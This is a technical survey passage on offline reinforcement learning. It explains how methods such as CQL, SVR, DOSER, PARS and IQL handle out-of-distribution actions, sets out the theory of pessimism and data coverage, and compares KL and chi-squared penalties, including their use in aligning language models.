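Researchers first used random network distillation (RND) to encourage online agents to explore. For offline learning, Nikulin and colleagues subtract the RND score from the next state's value to discourage unfamiliar actions. Rezaeifar and colleagues had earlier concluded that RND could not distinguish logged continuous actions from others well enough for this purpose. Nikulin and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Walker2d medium dataset, using random actions and logged actions with added noise. RND separated both from the logged actions about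 as well as an ensemble of 25 trained critics did.

The only difference Nikulin and colleagues found in the earlier code was that the predictor had two fewer layers than the prior. A predictor that is too small can't match the prior even on logged data, so its error is high everywhere. But the published settings were incomplete, and the cause remains uncertain. Because a predictor that is too large can match the prior on unlogged actions as well, they made the two networks similar in size.

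Even with a score that separated the actions, the agent performed worse than CQL. A diagnostic experiment removed the critic and trained the actor mainly to minimize the novelty score, which should have taught it to imitate the log. Instead, the actor's actions still scored well above logged actions, and in some cases they moved further from the data. The score's gradient did not lead the actor to better actions, even though the score could identify bad ones.

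The cause was the way the prior combined the state and the action. The usual approach joins them into one input. Nikulin and colleagues instead passed the action through the network and used the state to rescale and shift the hidden units h:

γ(s) × h + β(s)

Here γ(s) and β(s) are computed from the state, not the discount factor and the behavior policy. With this conditioning, known as FiLM, the actor reached low scores and imitated the logged actions. In a small example with two-dimensional actions, the gradients of the new score pointed towards the logged actions from everywhere, whereas those of the original score did so only from nearby.

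Each state in that example had a single cluster of logged actions, so it doesn't show what happens at the obstacle, where a smooth score might have a low point between the two modes.

The resulting agent, SAC-RND, used only two critics and averaged 85.2 on the 18 locomotion datasets, the same as EDAC. On AntMaze it totaled 460, compared with 502 for MSG and 378 for IQL, an in-sample method. Its results there were unstable, with a standard deviation of 36 points across four runs on one of the medium mazes.

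## Lowering the estimated value of unsupported actions

SAC-RND subtracts a novelty score from its value estimates. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the best-known value penalty, lowers the estimates for actions that are not in the dataset, without using a separate detector.

### CQL: lowering values under the policy and raising them in the data

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add one term to the critic's loss. In each logged state, the critic minimizes

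α × (mean Q over the policy's actions − mean Q over the logged actions) + ½ × (mean squared Bellman error over the logged actions)

The term weighted by α lowers the estimates for actions the policy favors and raises those for actions in the log. If the critic is a table with a separate entry for every action, the entry for action a contributes

α(π(a|s) − β(a|s)) Q(s,a) + ½ β(a|s) (Q(s,a) − target)²

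Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s,a) to zero gives

Q(s,a) = target − α(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

The amount subtracted from the target is the penalty. For α = 1 and an action that the policy takes half the time, it is:

| Policy's probability π | Behavior policy's probability β | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 99 |

CQL therefore acts as a soft detector, penalizing an action more the rarer it is in the log. It needs no density model because it can compute both means from samples, one set from the actor and the other from the log. If π gives an action nonzero probability but β gives it zero, no logged target counteracts the penalty, and the action's table entry falls without limit. An unlogged action that the policy never takes receives no penalty.

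The penalty is negative where π is smaller than β, so CQL can overestimate the values of individual actions. But the average penalty over the policy's own actions is α Σ(π − β)²/β, which is never negative, so CQL with exact targets never overestimates the value of the policy as a whole. The underestimation accumulates through bootstrapping, so an average penalty of 1 in every state lowers the policy's value by 100 when γ = 0.99.

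The usual implementation replaces the mean over the policy's actions with log Σ exp Q(s,a), a smooth version of the maximum. This mainly lowers the highest estimates, which an actor would exploit.

Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with actual returns on three Hopper datasets. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43, or by 23 to 157 without the term that raises the values of logged actions. BEAR's predictions were too high by 4 to 1,399, and the lowest estimate among 20 critics was too high by at least 2,470. BEAR's critic also tended to rate the best of several random actions above the logged ones, even on expert data, while CQL's generally did not. A policy constraint like BEAR's can thus keep the actor near the data while leaving large errors in the critic.

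### The cost for rare good actions

CQL's penalty depends on density, so it has the same weakness as a distribution constraint. Suppose 95% of the logged actions in a state are bad and 5% are good, and the policy has learned to take the good action 90% of the time. CQL lowers the good action's estimated value by (0.9/0.05 − 1)α = 17α and raises the bad action's by about 0.9α. The good action still has the higher estimate only if its value was more than about 17.9α above the bad action's before these changes.

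This does not always ruin the result. CQL scored between 91 and 111 on three datasets that combined random and expert behavior. But Mao, Zhang and colleagues varied the proportions in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and found that CQL's scores dropped sharply when the expert share fell to 20%.

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reduces excess pessimism by combining conservative estimation with targets that span several logged steps. These targets pull the estimates toward the behavior policy's values. The method outperformed one-step methods on D4RL.

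### Reweighted CQL for uneven data

Behavior often varies more in some states than in others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Heteroskedastic Data Via Support Constraints* gives the example of drivers who nearly all stop at a red light but differ widely when merging onto a highway. Some merge quickly and safely, while many hesitate or merge dangerously. A method that must stay equally close to the behavior policy in every state either copies the hesitant drivers or allows too much deviation from the usual behavior at the red light.

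The paper's method, CQL (ReDS), trains a second policy to find actions that are common in the log but poor. It then lowers the critic's estimates under a mixture of this policy and the current one. In the example above, suppose the mixture is equal and the second policy always picks the bad action. The good action's penalty falls from 17α to 8α, and the bad action's bonus falls from about 0.9α to 0.4α. The good action therefore needs less than half the lead it needed before, while the penalty for an action missing from the log still has no upper limit. The method outperformed existing ones in Atari games, navigation and robot manipulation from images.

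### Mildly conservative Q-learning

An unlogged action does harm only if the critic values it above the best supported action. *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains the critic to value unlogged actions just below the best supported one. If the best supported action is worth 50, the target for an unlogged action is just under 50, even if its true value is 5. That estimate is much too high, but an agent that takes the highest-valued action still chooses the supported one.

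In practice, Lyu and colleagues' method (MCQ) draws ten actions from an autoencoder trained on the log and uses the highest of the actions' estimated values as the target. It applies this target to every action sampled from the actor, without checking whether the action is OOD, because the researchers consider estimates of β too unreliable for that check.

Rare good actions can still be undervalued. If the action worth 50 makes up 5% of the log and the others are worth 30, ten samples include it only 40% of the time, so the average target is 38. Ordinary training on the logged examples pulls the estimate back towards 50, and the final estimate depends on how the two losses are weighted. Lyu and colleagues found that the ordinary loss needs at least 70% of the weight for good results, and that the estimates collapse when it has 50%.

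If the autoencoder generates OOD actions, their overestimated values can enter the target. Lyu and colleagues limit the resulting excess to

(1 − (1 − 2e)ᴺ) × r_max/(1 − γ)

where e is the largest total variation distance between the model and the behavior policy, N is the number of samples and r_max is the largest possible reward. With e = 0.05, N = 10, r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 65 on a scale where no true value exceeds 100. The guarantee is useful only if the behavior model is very accurate.

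MCQ averaged 79 on 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 67 for CQL. The difference was clearest on the three random datasets, where MCQ's scores totaled 77 and CQL's totaled 31.

### SVR: penalizing only what lies outside the support

Supported value regularization (SVR), the method of Mao and colleagues, lowers the estimates for actions outside the support towards the lowest possible value, Q_min, and leaves the rest to ordinary training. It does this without classifying any action. Let u be a distribution that covers every action. SVR adds the following penalty to the critic's loss, with a weight α:

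mean of (Q − Q_min)² over actions from u − mean of (u/β)(Q − Q_min)² over logged actions

The ratio u/β corrects for how often each action appears in the log, so the subtracted part cancels the penalty on every supported action. Suppose 90% of drivers at a junction turn left, 10% turn right and nobody reverses, and u gives each action a probability of one third. The first mean penalizes all three actions with weight 1/3. The second mean, which is subtracted, gives left a weight of 0.9 × (1/3)/0.9 = 1/3 and right the same weight, so only the penalty on reversing, which never appears in the log, remains.

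SVR needs the density only at logged actions, where a density model has the most data. Its main version uses a Gaussian model, although Wang and colleagues describe it as relying on an autoencoder. Replacing the Gaussian with an autoencoder brought only marginal gains. In the steering example, the Gaussian's high density at the collision does no harm because SVR never evaluates it there, which may be why a Gaussian is good enough. Errors at the logged actions do matter, though. The fitted Gaussian has a density of 0.30 at each mode, where the true density is about 2, so the subtracted part is more than six times too large and pushes the logged actions' estimates upward.

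Mao and colleagues prove that SVR converges to the best policy within the support when the densities are exact and the values are stored in a table. They tested this in a maze, using data from a random policy with every rightward move removed from one region. SVR found the best route within the support, while CQL avoided overestimation but did not converge to a good policy. In the mixtures of random and expert data, SVR outperformed CQL at nearly every proportion, and its lead grew as the expert share fell.

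The distribution u determines how the penalty is spread across actions. Mao and colleagues center u on the actor's current action, where overestimation is most likely. A uniform u spread the penalty too thinly on several datasets, and a very narrow u made training unstable on one dataset.

### DOSER: penalizing some unsupported actions and rewarding others

SVR treats every unsupported action as bad, but reversing at the junction may be right if a truck blocks the road. DOSER tries to tell the difference. When its diffusion model flags an action as OOD, a second model, trained on the logged steps, predicts the next state. DOSER also predicts the next state for the best of ten actions sampled from the behavior model. The flagged action is harmful if either of two conditions holds:

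- its predicted next state is unfamiliar, according to a diffusion model of the logged states;
- its predicted next state has a lower value than the one that follows the best sampled action.

DOSER trains the critic to give harmful actions the lowest possible value. Any other flagged action has the target

0.9 × (value of the best sampled action + difference between the two next states' values)

Suppose the best sampled action is worth 50, and the next state is worth 53 after the flagged action and 48 after the sampled one. The flagged action gets a bonus of 5 for its better next state, so its target is 0.9 × (50 + 5) = 49.5, which still ranks it below the sampled action. It would rank higher only if its next state were worth over about 5.6 more than the sampled action's.

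The rule also leaves out the reward for the step itself, so an action that loses 10 points of reward but leads to a state worth 1 point more counts as beneficial.

Wang and colleagues tested the components on nine locomotion datasets:

| Version | Total score |
|---|---|
| penalizes every flagged action | 824 |
| penalizes harmful actions only | 829 |
| also gives the bonus | 839 |

The full version of DOSER scored 4.2 points higher than the uniform penalty on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, but at most 0.3 points higher on three of the nine datasets. Each score averages only four training runs, and the standard deviations are often larger than the gains. Without the bonus, selective penalties did worse than the uniform penalty on three datasets. Most of DOSER's performance therefore comes from penalizing flagged actions, rather than from the selective penalties or the bonus.

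Selective treatment also depends on how accurately the model predicts next states. Wang and colleagues replaced the model trained for 100,000 steps with versions saved after 10,000 and 20,000. The agents did worse on both HalfCheetah datasets tested, and on one of them a poorly trained model could do more harm than having no model. In another test, they treated a flagged action as harmful whenever five next-state models disagreed strongly about its outcome. This filtered out fewer than 5% of actions and did not noticeably improve the scores. They take this as a sign that the model generalizes well to moderately unusual actions. But models trained on the same log can make the same error. At the obstacle, models trained only on safe passes might all predict a familiar state beyond it, and DOSER could then reward the collision.

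Wang and colleagues also found that the critic gave higher values to actions labeled beneficial than to those labeled harmful. This is weak evidence that the labels are correct, because the labels determined the critic's training targets.

### PARS: penalizing actions that nobody can take

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* introduces PARS, an algorithm based on its analysis of linear extrapolation. If a robot's torques must lie between −1 and 1, PARS samples torques between 100 and 200 in either direction, or ten times further out, and trains the critic to give them the lowest possible value. PARS needs no detector, because these actions are certain to be impossible. The low values far away tend to make the estimates slope downward from the edge of the data. Penalties just outside the allowed range worked less well, probably because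 they distorted the estimates for possible actions.

PARS also multiplies all rewards by a large constant and uses layer normalization in the critic. With larger targets, small differences between actions produce larger differences in value, so the network must distinguish similar inputs more finely. Raising the estimate for a logged action then has less effect on actions far from it. In the paper's demonstration with points inside a circle, combining layer normalization with targets 100 times larger lowered the outputs outside the circle relative to those inside.

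Neither technique directly addresses gaps between modes of the logged actions. The action 0, which causes a collision, lies between the logged actions −0.8 and +0.8, so a downward slope beyond the outermost data has little effect on its estimated value. In such gaps, PARS relies on the imitation penalty it inherits from TD3+BC.

| Method | Nine locomotion datasets | Six AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
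| CQL | 699 | 218 to 304 |
| IQL | 693 | 378 to 392 |
| MCQ | 796 | 28 |
| SVR | 823 | not reported |
| DOSER | 839 | not reported |
| PARS | 849 | 535 |

The ranges reflect differences between published comparisons. MCQ never reached the goal in any AntMaze maze except the simplest, which shows that mild conservatism can fail when rewards are sparse. PARS scored 66 and 51 on two larger "ultra" mazes, where no other method in the main comparison exceeded 23. But PARS uses four critics on AntMaze and ten on locomotion, with settings tuned for each dataset, so the totals do not isolate the effect of its penalty.

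A test on IQL, which trains without unlogged actions, helps separate the effects of the two techniques. Reward scaling with normalization raised IQL's score on one of the large mazes from 45 to 60, and adding the penalty on impossible actions raised it only to about 61. Reward scaling therefore seems to improve the estimates for logged actions too, so its benefit to PARS may not come only from controlling OOD actions.

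### IQL: never evaluating unlogged actions in training

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is an in-sample method. It trains a value network V(s) on the critic's estimates for logged actions and uses r + γV(s') as the critic's target.

IQL uses expectile regression to approximate a maximum instead of an average, weighting squared errors by τ when V is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. Suppose half the logged actions in similar states are worth 10 and half are worth 0. With τ = 0.5, V is the average, 5. With τ = 0.9, it is 9, because 0.9 × (10 − 9) = 0.1 × 9. But if only 10% of the actions are worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, the same τ gives a V of 5. IQL therefore also undervalues good actions that are rare, although it never penalizes them.

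The actor learns to imitate the logged actions, as in AWAC, with each action weighted by exp(α(Q(s,a) − V(s))). The resulting policy can still produce unlogged actions, for instance by averaging the left and right actions at the obstacle. But if passing on the right is worth 1 more than passing on the left and α = 3, the right-hand actions get 20 times the weight and the mean moves to 0.72, close to the logged +0.8. The policy can also produce unlogged actions when it samples from the Gaussian or generalizes to states missing from the log.

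The PARS paper argues that a highly expressive policy would give almost no probability to actions outside the logged clusters. That would remove the collision, but also any better action between the clusters. Such a policy does not make IQL's critic reliable for unlogged actions, because nothing in training lowers its estimates for them. If a program generates several candidate actions at deployment and picks the one with the highest estimate, it can select an overestimated action that IQL never evaluated in training.

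## How support constraints relate to pessimism in theory

Policy constraints and value penalties both discourage an agent from choosing actions whose values are badly estimated. Offline reinforcement learning theory relates them through pessimism, the principle of acting on value estimates lowered in proportion to their uncertainty. A support constraint only requires identifying which actions the data supports, whereas a pessimistic method also requires a bound on the error of each value estimate.

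### A support constraint as an extreme penalty

A pessimistic agent takes the action with the highest value of Q(s,a) − Γ(s,a), where the penalty Γ grows with uncertainty. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so every value lies between 0 and 100. Let Γ be 0 where β(a|s) is above ε and 101 elsewhere. An unsupported action then has a penalized value of at most −1, while a supported one has at least 0. The maximum is therefore always attained by a supported action, so the Bellman targets are the same as under a hard support constraint.

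A hard support constraint is a limiting case of pessimism if each state has at least one supported action and the penalty on unsupported actions is larger than the range of the critic's value estimates. That range can far exceed the range of the true values if the critic diverges.

A support constraint treats every supported action as if the agent knew its value exactly. It gives these actions a penalty of 0, which is reasonable only if the estimates have no error. The penalty of 100 or more on unsupported actions is reasonable when nothing is known about them, since values lie between 0 and 100 and no estimate in that range can be wrong by more than 100.

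### Two supported actions with different amounts of data

Suppose the log for one state contains action A 1,000 times, with a mean reward of 0.6, and action B once, with a reward of 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the episode ends after one action. B makes up about 0.1% of the log, so both actions are in the support if the threshold ε is 0.05%. An agent that takes the supported action with the highest mean reward picks B because of a single reward.

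Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower estimate for each action, equal to the average of its n independent rewards minus √(ln 20 / (2n)). The true mean is at least this high with a probability of at least 95%. The margin is about 0.04 for A and 1.22 for B, so the lower estimates are about 0.56 and −0.22, and a pessimist picks A. B would need eight rewards of 1 to overtake A.

Raising ε to 1% would also exclude B, but an action's probability is a poor substitute for its number of examples. An action with a probability of 0.1% in a state that occurs ten million times has about 10,000 examples, enough to estimate its mean reward to within about 0.01, yet a 1% threshold excludes it. If a state occurs only twice, with a different action each time, each action has an estimated probability of 50% and passes the threshold with one example.

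Pessimism can also reduce reward. If B always gives a reward of 1, the pessimistic policy gets 0.4 less on every attempt. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that pessimistic policies avoid regions with uninformative data even if the true values there are high.

### Exact values in deterministic problems

If rewards were not random, one example would show that B is better. Fujimoto and colleagues prove a guarantee for batch-constrained Q-learning in deterministic problems with finitely many states and actions. They also assume that the log is coherent, meaning that every nonterminal next state in it also appears as a state with a logged action. Logs of complete episodes meet this condition.

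Under these assumptions, the log determines a policy's exact value for every reward function if and only if the policy uses only logged state-action pairs. Batch-constrained Q-learning converges to the best such policy. From any logged state, that policy does at least as well as the behavior policy, even if the log omits most actions.

The guarantee does not hold when outcomes are random, because exact evaluation then requires the frequencies in the log to equal the true probabilities, which may take infinitely many samples. The proofs also assume that values are stored in a table, so they do not cover BCQ's neural networks.

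### BEAR's trade-off between coverage and optimality

Kumar and colleagues allow for errors in the value estimates. Their analysis restricts the Bellman target to a set of policies Π and describes that set with two constants:

- **Suboptimality, α(Π),** is the largest loss in any state from restricting a single backup of the exact optimal values to policies in Π. It is 0 if Π contains an optimal policy.
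- **Concentrability, C(Π),** limits how much more often policies in Π can visit a state than the data do. It is 1 if Π contains only the behavior policy, and it can be infinite if a policy in Π can reach states missing from the data.

After many rounds of training, the average gap between the learned policy's value and the optimal value is at most

γ C(Π) D / (1 − γ)² + α(Π) / (1 − γ)

D is the largest average Bellman error that a policy in Π can select in each state, averaged over the logged states. Enlarging Π raises C(Π) and lowers α(Π). With a support constraint, the threshold ε controls both.

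Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a grid. The goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the logged behavior mostly goes to the bottom right, with a little random exploration. Unconstrained training spread large errors from rarely visited squares to well-covered ones. Evaluating only the behavior policy reduced this spread but led to a poor route. An intermediate constraint kept most of the errors in the rarely visited squares and still allowed a good route.

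They also prove that a support constraint keeps concentrability finite:

C(Π) ≤ C(β) × (1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) f(ε)))

Here C(β) is the concentrability of the behavior policy alone, and f(ε) is the frequency in the data of the rarest state that a policy in Π can reach. If f(ε) = 0.1%, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the factor multiplying C(β) is about 98,000. The bound is then finite but too loose to be of much use in predicting how the agent will perform.

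The theorem takes the Bellman errors as given, so it does not limit errors caused by small samples. In the two-action example, Π includes the policy that always picks B. If B is really worth 0.25, D is at least 0.75, no matter how accurate the estimate for A is. A single badly estimated action within the support can therefore make the bound useless.

### Supported actions that lead to rare states

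The term f(ε) appears because a support constraint applies to each state separately. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, only one sequence reaches the goal, and the behavior policy chooses at random. Each correct choice has a probability of 50%, so it is well within the support, but only about one logged episode in a million contains the whole sequence. A support constraint allows an agent to follow this sequence even where the log has almost no data.

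*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) applies a threshold b to the joint density μ(s,a), which measures how often a state and an action occur together. In the Bellman target, every pair with an estimated density below b gets a value of 0. This is the most pessimistic estimate possible because the paper assumes that values are never negative. The method thus implements the limiting case of pessimism, filtering state-action pairs instead of actions alone.

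They tested the new method on two small tasks with rare events. As the dataset grew, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) at first found the best policy less often, because rare states began to appear with too few examples to estimate their values. It recovered only with much more data. SPIBB failed on one task because it had to estimate the behavior policy from the same few examples. The new method found the best policy on both tasks, with b set to require about ten examples per state-action pair. On Hopper, BCQ's performance rose and then collapsed, and filtering out the rarest 2% of states prevented the collapse.

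The theoretical guarantee compares the learned policy with any policy that seldom leaves the well-covered region. Part of the possible shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of logged steps. If the comparison policy leaves the region with probability e, the bound includes a further term of e/(1 − γ) times the largest possible value, V_max. Errors in the density model add

6 (U/b) V_max × density error / (1 − γ)³

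where U is the highest density that any policy can give a state-action pair, and the density error is the total variation distance between the estimated and true densities. With γ = 0.99, U = 1 and b = 0.001, this term is below V_max only if the density error is less than about two in ten billion. For long tasks, then, the theorem is informative only with an almost perfect density model.

The theorem also assumes that the critic can represent the filtered targets well. Within the well-covered region, the method does not penalize uncertainty, so it treats an action with ten examples the same as one with a thousand.

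*Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) takes a softer approach to rare states. It adds a penalty to CQL that lowers the values of unfamiliar states, which it identifies by disagreement between models of the environment. The learned values never exceed the true ones if rewards and transition probabilities are known exactly and the new penalty is small enough relative to CQL's own. A second theorem guarantees that unfamiliar states get lower values on average than logged ones, but it requires the new penalty to be large enough.

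### Why covering one good policy is enough

A short argument explains why a pessimist needs good data only on the best action. Suppose that the true value of every action is within Γ(a) of its estimate. Let a* be the best action and â the one the pessimist picks. Then

true value of â ≥ lower estimate of â ≥ lower estimate of a* ≥ true value of a* − 2Γ(a*)

The first inequality holds because the lower estimates are valid, and the second because the pessimist picks the action with the highest lower estimate. The third holds because the original estimate for a* may be too low by as much as Γ(a*), and the penalty subtracts another Γ(a*). The pessimist therefore loses at most 2Γ(a*), however little data there is on the other actions.

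An agent that picks the action with the highest unpenalized estimate can lose up to Γ(a*) + Γ(â). Since â could be any action, a useful guarantee requires good data on all of them. If A is the best action in the two-action example, the pessimist loses at most 0.08, while the limit for the other agent is 1.26. Rewards never exceed 1, so a limit of 1.26 is uninformative. If B is the best action, the pessimist's limit is 2.45, which is also uninformative.

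*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends this result to tasks with H steps. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts Γ, limits the result to the range of possible values and takes the maximum over actions. If Γ is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step, the loss is at most twice the expected sum of Γ over the steps of the best policy.

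Jin and colleagues separate two sources of loss, spurious correlation and intrinsic uncertainty. Spurious correlation arises because the policy and the estimation errors come from the same data, so choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select actions whose estimates are too high by chance. A valid penalty removes this loss but not the loss from intrinsic uncertainty, which comes from limited data along the best policy's path. They prove that no algorithm can avoid this second loss in general, and that their algorithm is optimal up to factors that depend on the horizon and the number of features.

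The theorem mainly requires a valid Γ. The learned policy need not resemble the behavior policy, and the people or programs collecting the data may change their behavior as they go. Jin and colleagues construct a valid Γ for problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. If values are stored in a table, this Γ is proportional to 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of examples. There is no proof that the ensembles and novelty scores described earlier exceed the errors of a practical neural critic.

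Even the linear case can require many episodes. When the data cover the best policy well, the loss is on the order of d^1.5 H²/√K, where d is the number of features, H is the number of steps per episode, and K is the number of logged episodes. With ten features and 100 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this estimate falls below the maximum return of 100 only after ten million episodes.

Some of this looseness comes from sizing penalties for the worst possible randomness. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews penalties based on the estimated variance instead. With H steps and n examples, a Hoeffding-style penalty is on the order of H/√n. A Bernstein penalty replaces H with the standard deviation of the reward plus the next state's value. With 100 steps, 100 examples and a standard deviation of 5, the penalty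 falls from about 10 to about 0.5. This doesn't help with action B, which has only one observed reward and therefore a sample variance of 0. A variance-based bound needs an extra term for small samples, because otherwise B's penalty would be 0, as if its value were certain.

### Single-policy concentrability

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures coverage by single-policy concentrability, C*, which is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. All-policy concentrability is the largest such ratio across all policies.

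In the two-action example, C* is 1.001 if A is best and 1,001 if B is best. The all-policy figure is 1,001 in both cases, because it includes the policy that always picks B. For one-step problems with a single state and N examples, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic algorithm's expected loss is on the order of √(C*/N), apart from a logarithmic factor. Without that factor, √(C*/N) is about 0.03 if A is best and 1 if B is best. When C* is at least 2, no algorithm can guarantee a loss of smaller order.

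They also prove that picking the action with the highest average reward in the log can lose nearly 0.3 in expectation, even if the best action makes up about 91% of a large log. For example, suppose the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If ten of the others appear once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one has an average reward of 1 in the log and is picked over the best action.

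Pessimism is not always the best rule. If C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the log, and the expected loss from choosing the most common action falls exponentially with N. With C* = 1.5 and 100 examples, this loss is at most 0.003, while the guarantee for pessimism is on the order of 0.12. But the guarantee for choosing the most common action no longer holds once the best action makes up less than half of the log.

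The weight of the penalty determines which of these rules pessimism resembles. A very large weight makes the agent choose the most common action, and a very small one makes it choose the action with the highest average reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single weight is optimal for both kinds of log when there is only one state. With two or more states and one-step episodes, pessimism is optimal for every value of C*, up to logarithmic factors.

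For tasks with many steps and S states, they guarantee a loss on the order of √(S C* / ((1 − γ)⁵ N)) when C* is well above 1. With 1,000 states, C* = 2 and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 on a scale of 100 takes about 200 billion logged steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their lower bound implies only that more than ten million are necessary, so the true requirement could be much smaller. D4RL's datasets are much smaller than 200 billion steps, and the theorem does not apply to them directly because their states are continuous.

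C* measures coverage of states and actions together, so it also reflects how rare states are in the data. In the task with 20 choices, C* is about a million, although every correct action is well within the support. Pessimism doesn't make up for the missing data, but its penalties grow as examples become scarcer.

### Pessimism about whole policies

Penalizing every state-action pair separately can be too cautious. Suppose a policy earns x in one state and 1 − x in the next, where x is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The total is always 1, so an estimate that accounts for how the two rewards are related needs no penalty. But the lowest possible reward in each state is 0, so separate penalties could lower the estimated return to 0.

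Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by being pessimistic only about the total return from the starting state. Their method evaluates each candidate policy in two steps:

1. It collects all the Q-functions in a chosen class that have a small Bellman error on the log for that policy.
2. It takes the lowest value that any of them gives the policy at the starting state.

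The agent then chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. In the example, every Q-function that satisfies the relation between the rewards gives a total of 1, so the pessimistic estimate is also 1.

Xie and colleagues assume that the function class can closely approximate every candidate policy's Q-function, as well as the result of applying a Bellman backup to any function in the class. The learned policy's loss relative to a well-covered policy then shrinks as 1/√n, apart from approximation error. If a single behavior policy in the candidate set generated the data, the learned policy is never much worse than that policy. The method measures coverage by how large Bellman errors can be under the comparison policy when they are small on the data. This can be less demanding than a density ratio, because data on one state-action pair may determine the value of another.

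The method also doesn't require choosing a density threshold. The bound has an on-support part and an off-support part, but the boundary between them is used only in the proof, so the guarantee holds for the best possible boundary. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, have to choose the threshold b in advance, although settings are difficult to compare without running the agent.

The main limitation is computation, since the method has to search over all candidate policies. Xie and colleagues give a more practical version, but in general its bound on the loss shrinks only as n^(−1/5), so halving the bound takes 32 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the original. They did not test the method on benchmarks. *OPRIDE* (2026) builds on it to learn from preferences between logged behaviors.

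### KL and chi-squared penalties

KL penalties can be too strict with good actions that are rare in the log, as described earlier. As a measure of uncertainty, though, the KL divergence can be too lenient with actions that have almost no data. The chi-squared divergence is the average of π(a|s)/β(a|s) over the policy's own actions, minus 1. The following table compares the two for an agent that always takes one action, using a log of 1,000 examples and rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5:

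| Action's share of the log | KL | Chi-squared | Standard error of its mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 9 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99 | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 999 | 0.5 |

From the first row to the last, the standard error increases tenfold. The square root of the chi-squared divergence also increases about tenfold, but the KL divergence increases only threefold.

Limiting the chi-squared divergence between a policy and the policy that logged the data limits how much the agent can overestimate its own reward. If the reward estimates have a mean squared error of m on the logged actions, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that their average error on the policy's own actions is at most √(C m), where C is 1 plus the divergence. CQL's average penalty on the policy's own actions is a multiple of the same divergence.

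The weights of the two penalties are not directly comparable, so a fair comparison uses weights that suppress action B equally. With a chi-squared weight of 0.01 or a KL weight of 0.13, the agent takes B about 2% of the time. Suppose B is replaced by an action that also averages 1 but makes up 10% of the log, or about 100 examples. With the same weights, the chi-squared agent always takes this action, while the KL agent takes it only about 70% of the time. In this case, the chi-squared penalty better distinguishes a lucky reward from a well-supported one.

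*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to aligning language models, which means training them to give responses that people prefer. A prompt is the state and a complete response is the action, so each episode has one step. The data are pairs of responses from a reference model, which serves as the behavior policy, with each pair labeled to show the preferred response. Standard methods fit a reward to these labels and penalize the KL divergence from the reference model. With too much training, the model can still drift towards responses that the data do not cover, where the fitted reward is inaccurate, and the true quality of its responses falls.

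Huang and colleagues show that KL penalties are too weak to prevent this in general. Their χPO method modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. DPO scores a response by the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the new model and the reference model. χPO changes this function to add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the reference model covers the comparison policy, rather than every policy the model could learn.

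Another proposal combines DPO with ordinary imitation of the reference model's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that this does not give the same guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, a condition that large language models do not meet in practice.

The guarantee for χPO assumes that each response has an underlying reward and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards. This rules out cycles, in which people prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Huang and colleagues prove that, for general preferences, no algorithm can have such a guarantee if the data cover only a single good policy. A version of χPO that repeatedly trains against itself has a guarantee here, but requires the data to cover more than a single policy, though much less than all policies.

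## Measuring whether a trained agent leaves the data

The guarantees for support constraints and pessimism depend on how well the data cover a policy. To find out whether a particular agent stays within its data, someone has to measure its actions, because a good benchmark score can hide three different events. The agent may choose an unsupported action, the critic may overestimate the value of the chosen action, and the outcome may be worse than the behavior policy usually gets. All eight combinations can occur:

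| Unsupported action | Overestimated value | Bad outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | an agent trained on expert data switches to untried actions and falls |
| yes | yes | no | an untried action worth 60, but rated 80, replaces a logged one worth 50 |
| yes | no | yes | mode averaging steers a car into an obstacle, although the critic rates the collision correctly |
| yes | no | no | a driver correctly reverses because a truck blocks the junction |
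| no | yes | yes | an action with one lucky reward in the log replaces a better one |
| no | yes | no | the critic overrates every action in a state equally, so the choice stays the same |
| no | no | yes | a gust of wind topples a robot that took a well-tried action |
| no | no | no | the agent repeats a good logged action |

### Predicted value and measured return

The most direct test for overestimation is to run the policy from a given state, add up the discounted rewards and compare the total with the critic's estimate. Researchers used this test to find the large gaps on Hopper described earlier. The test requires the real task or a simulator.

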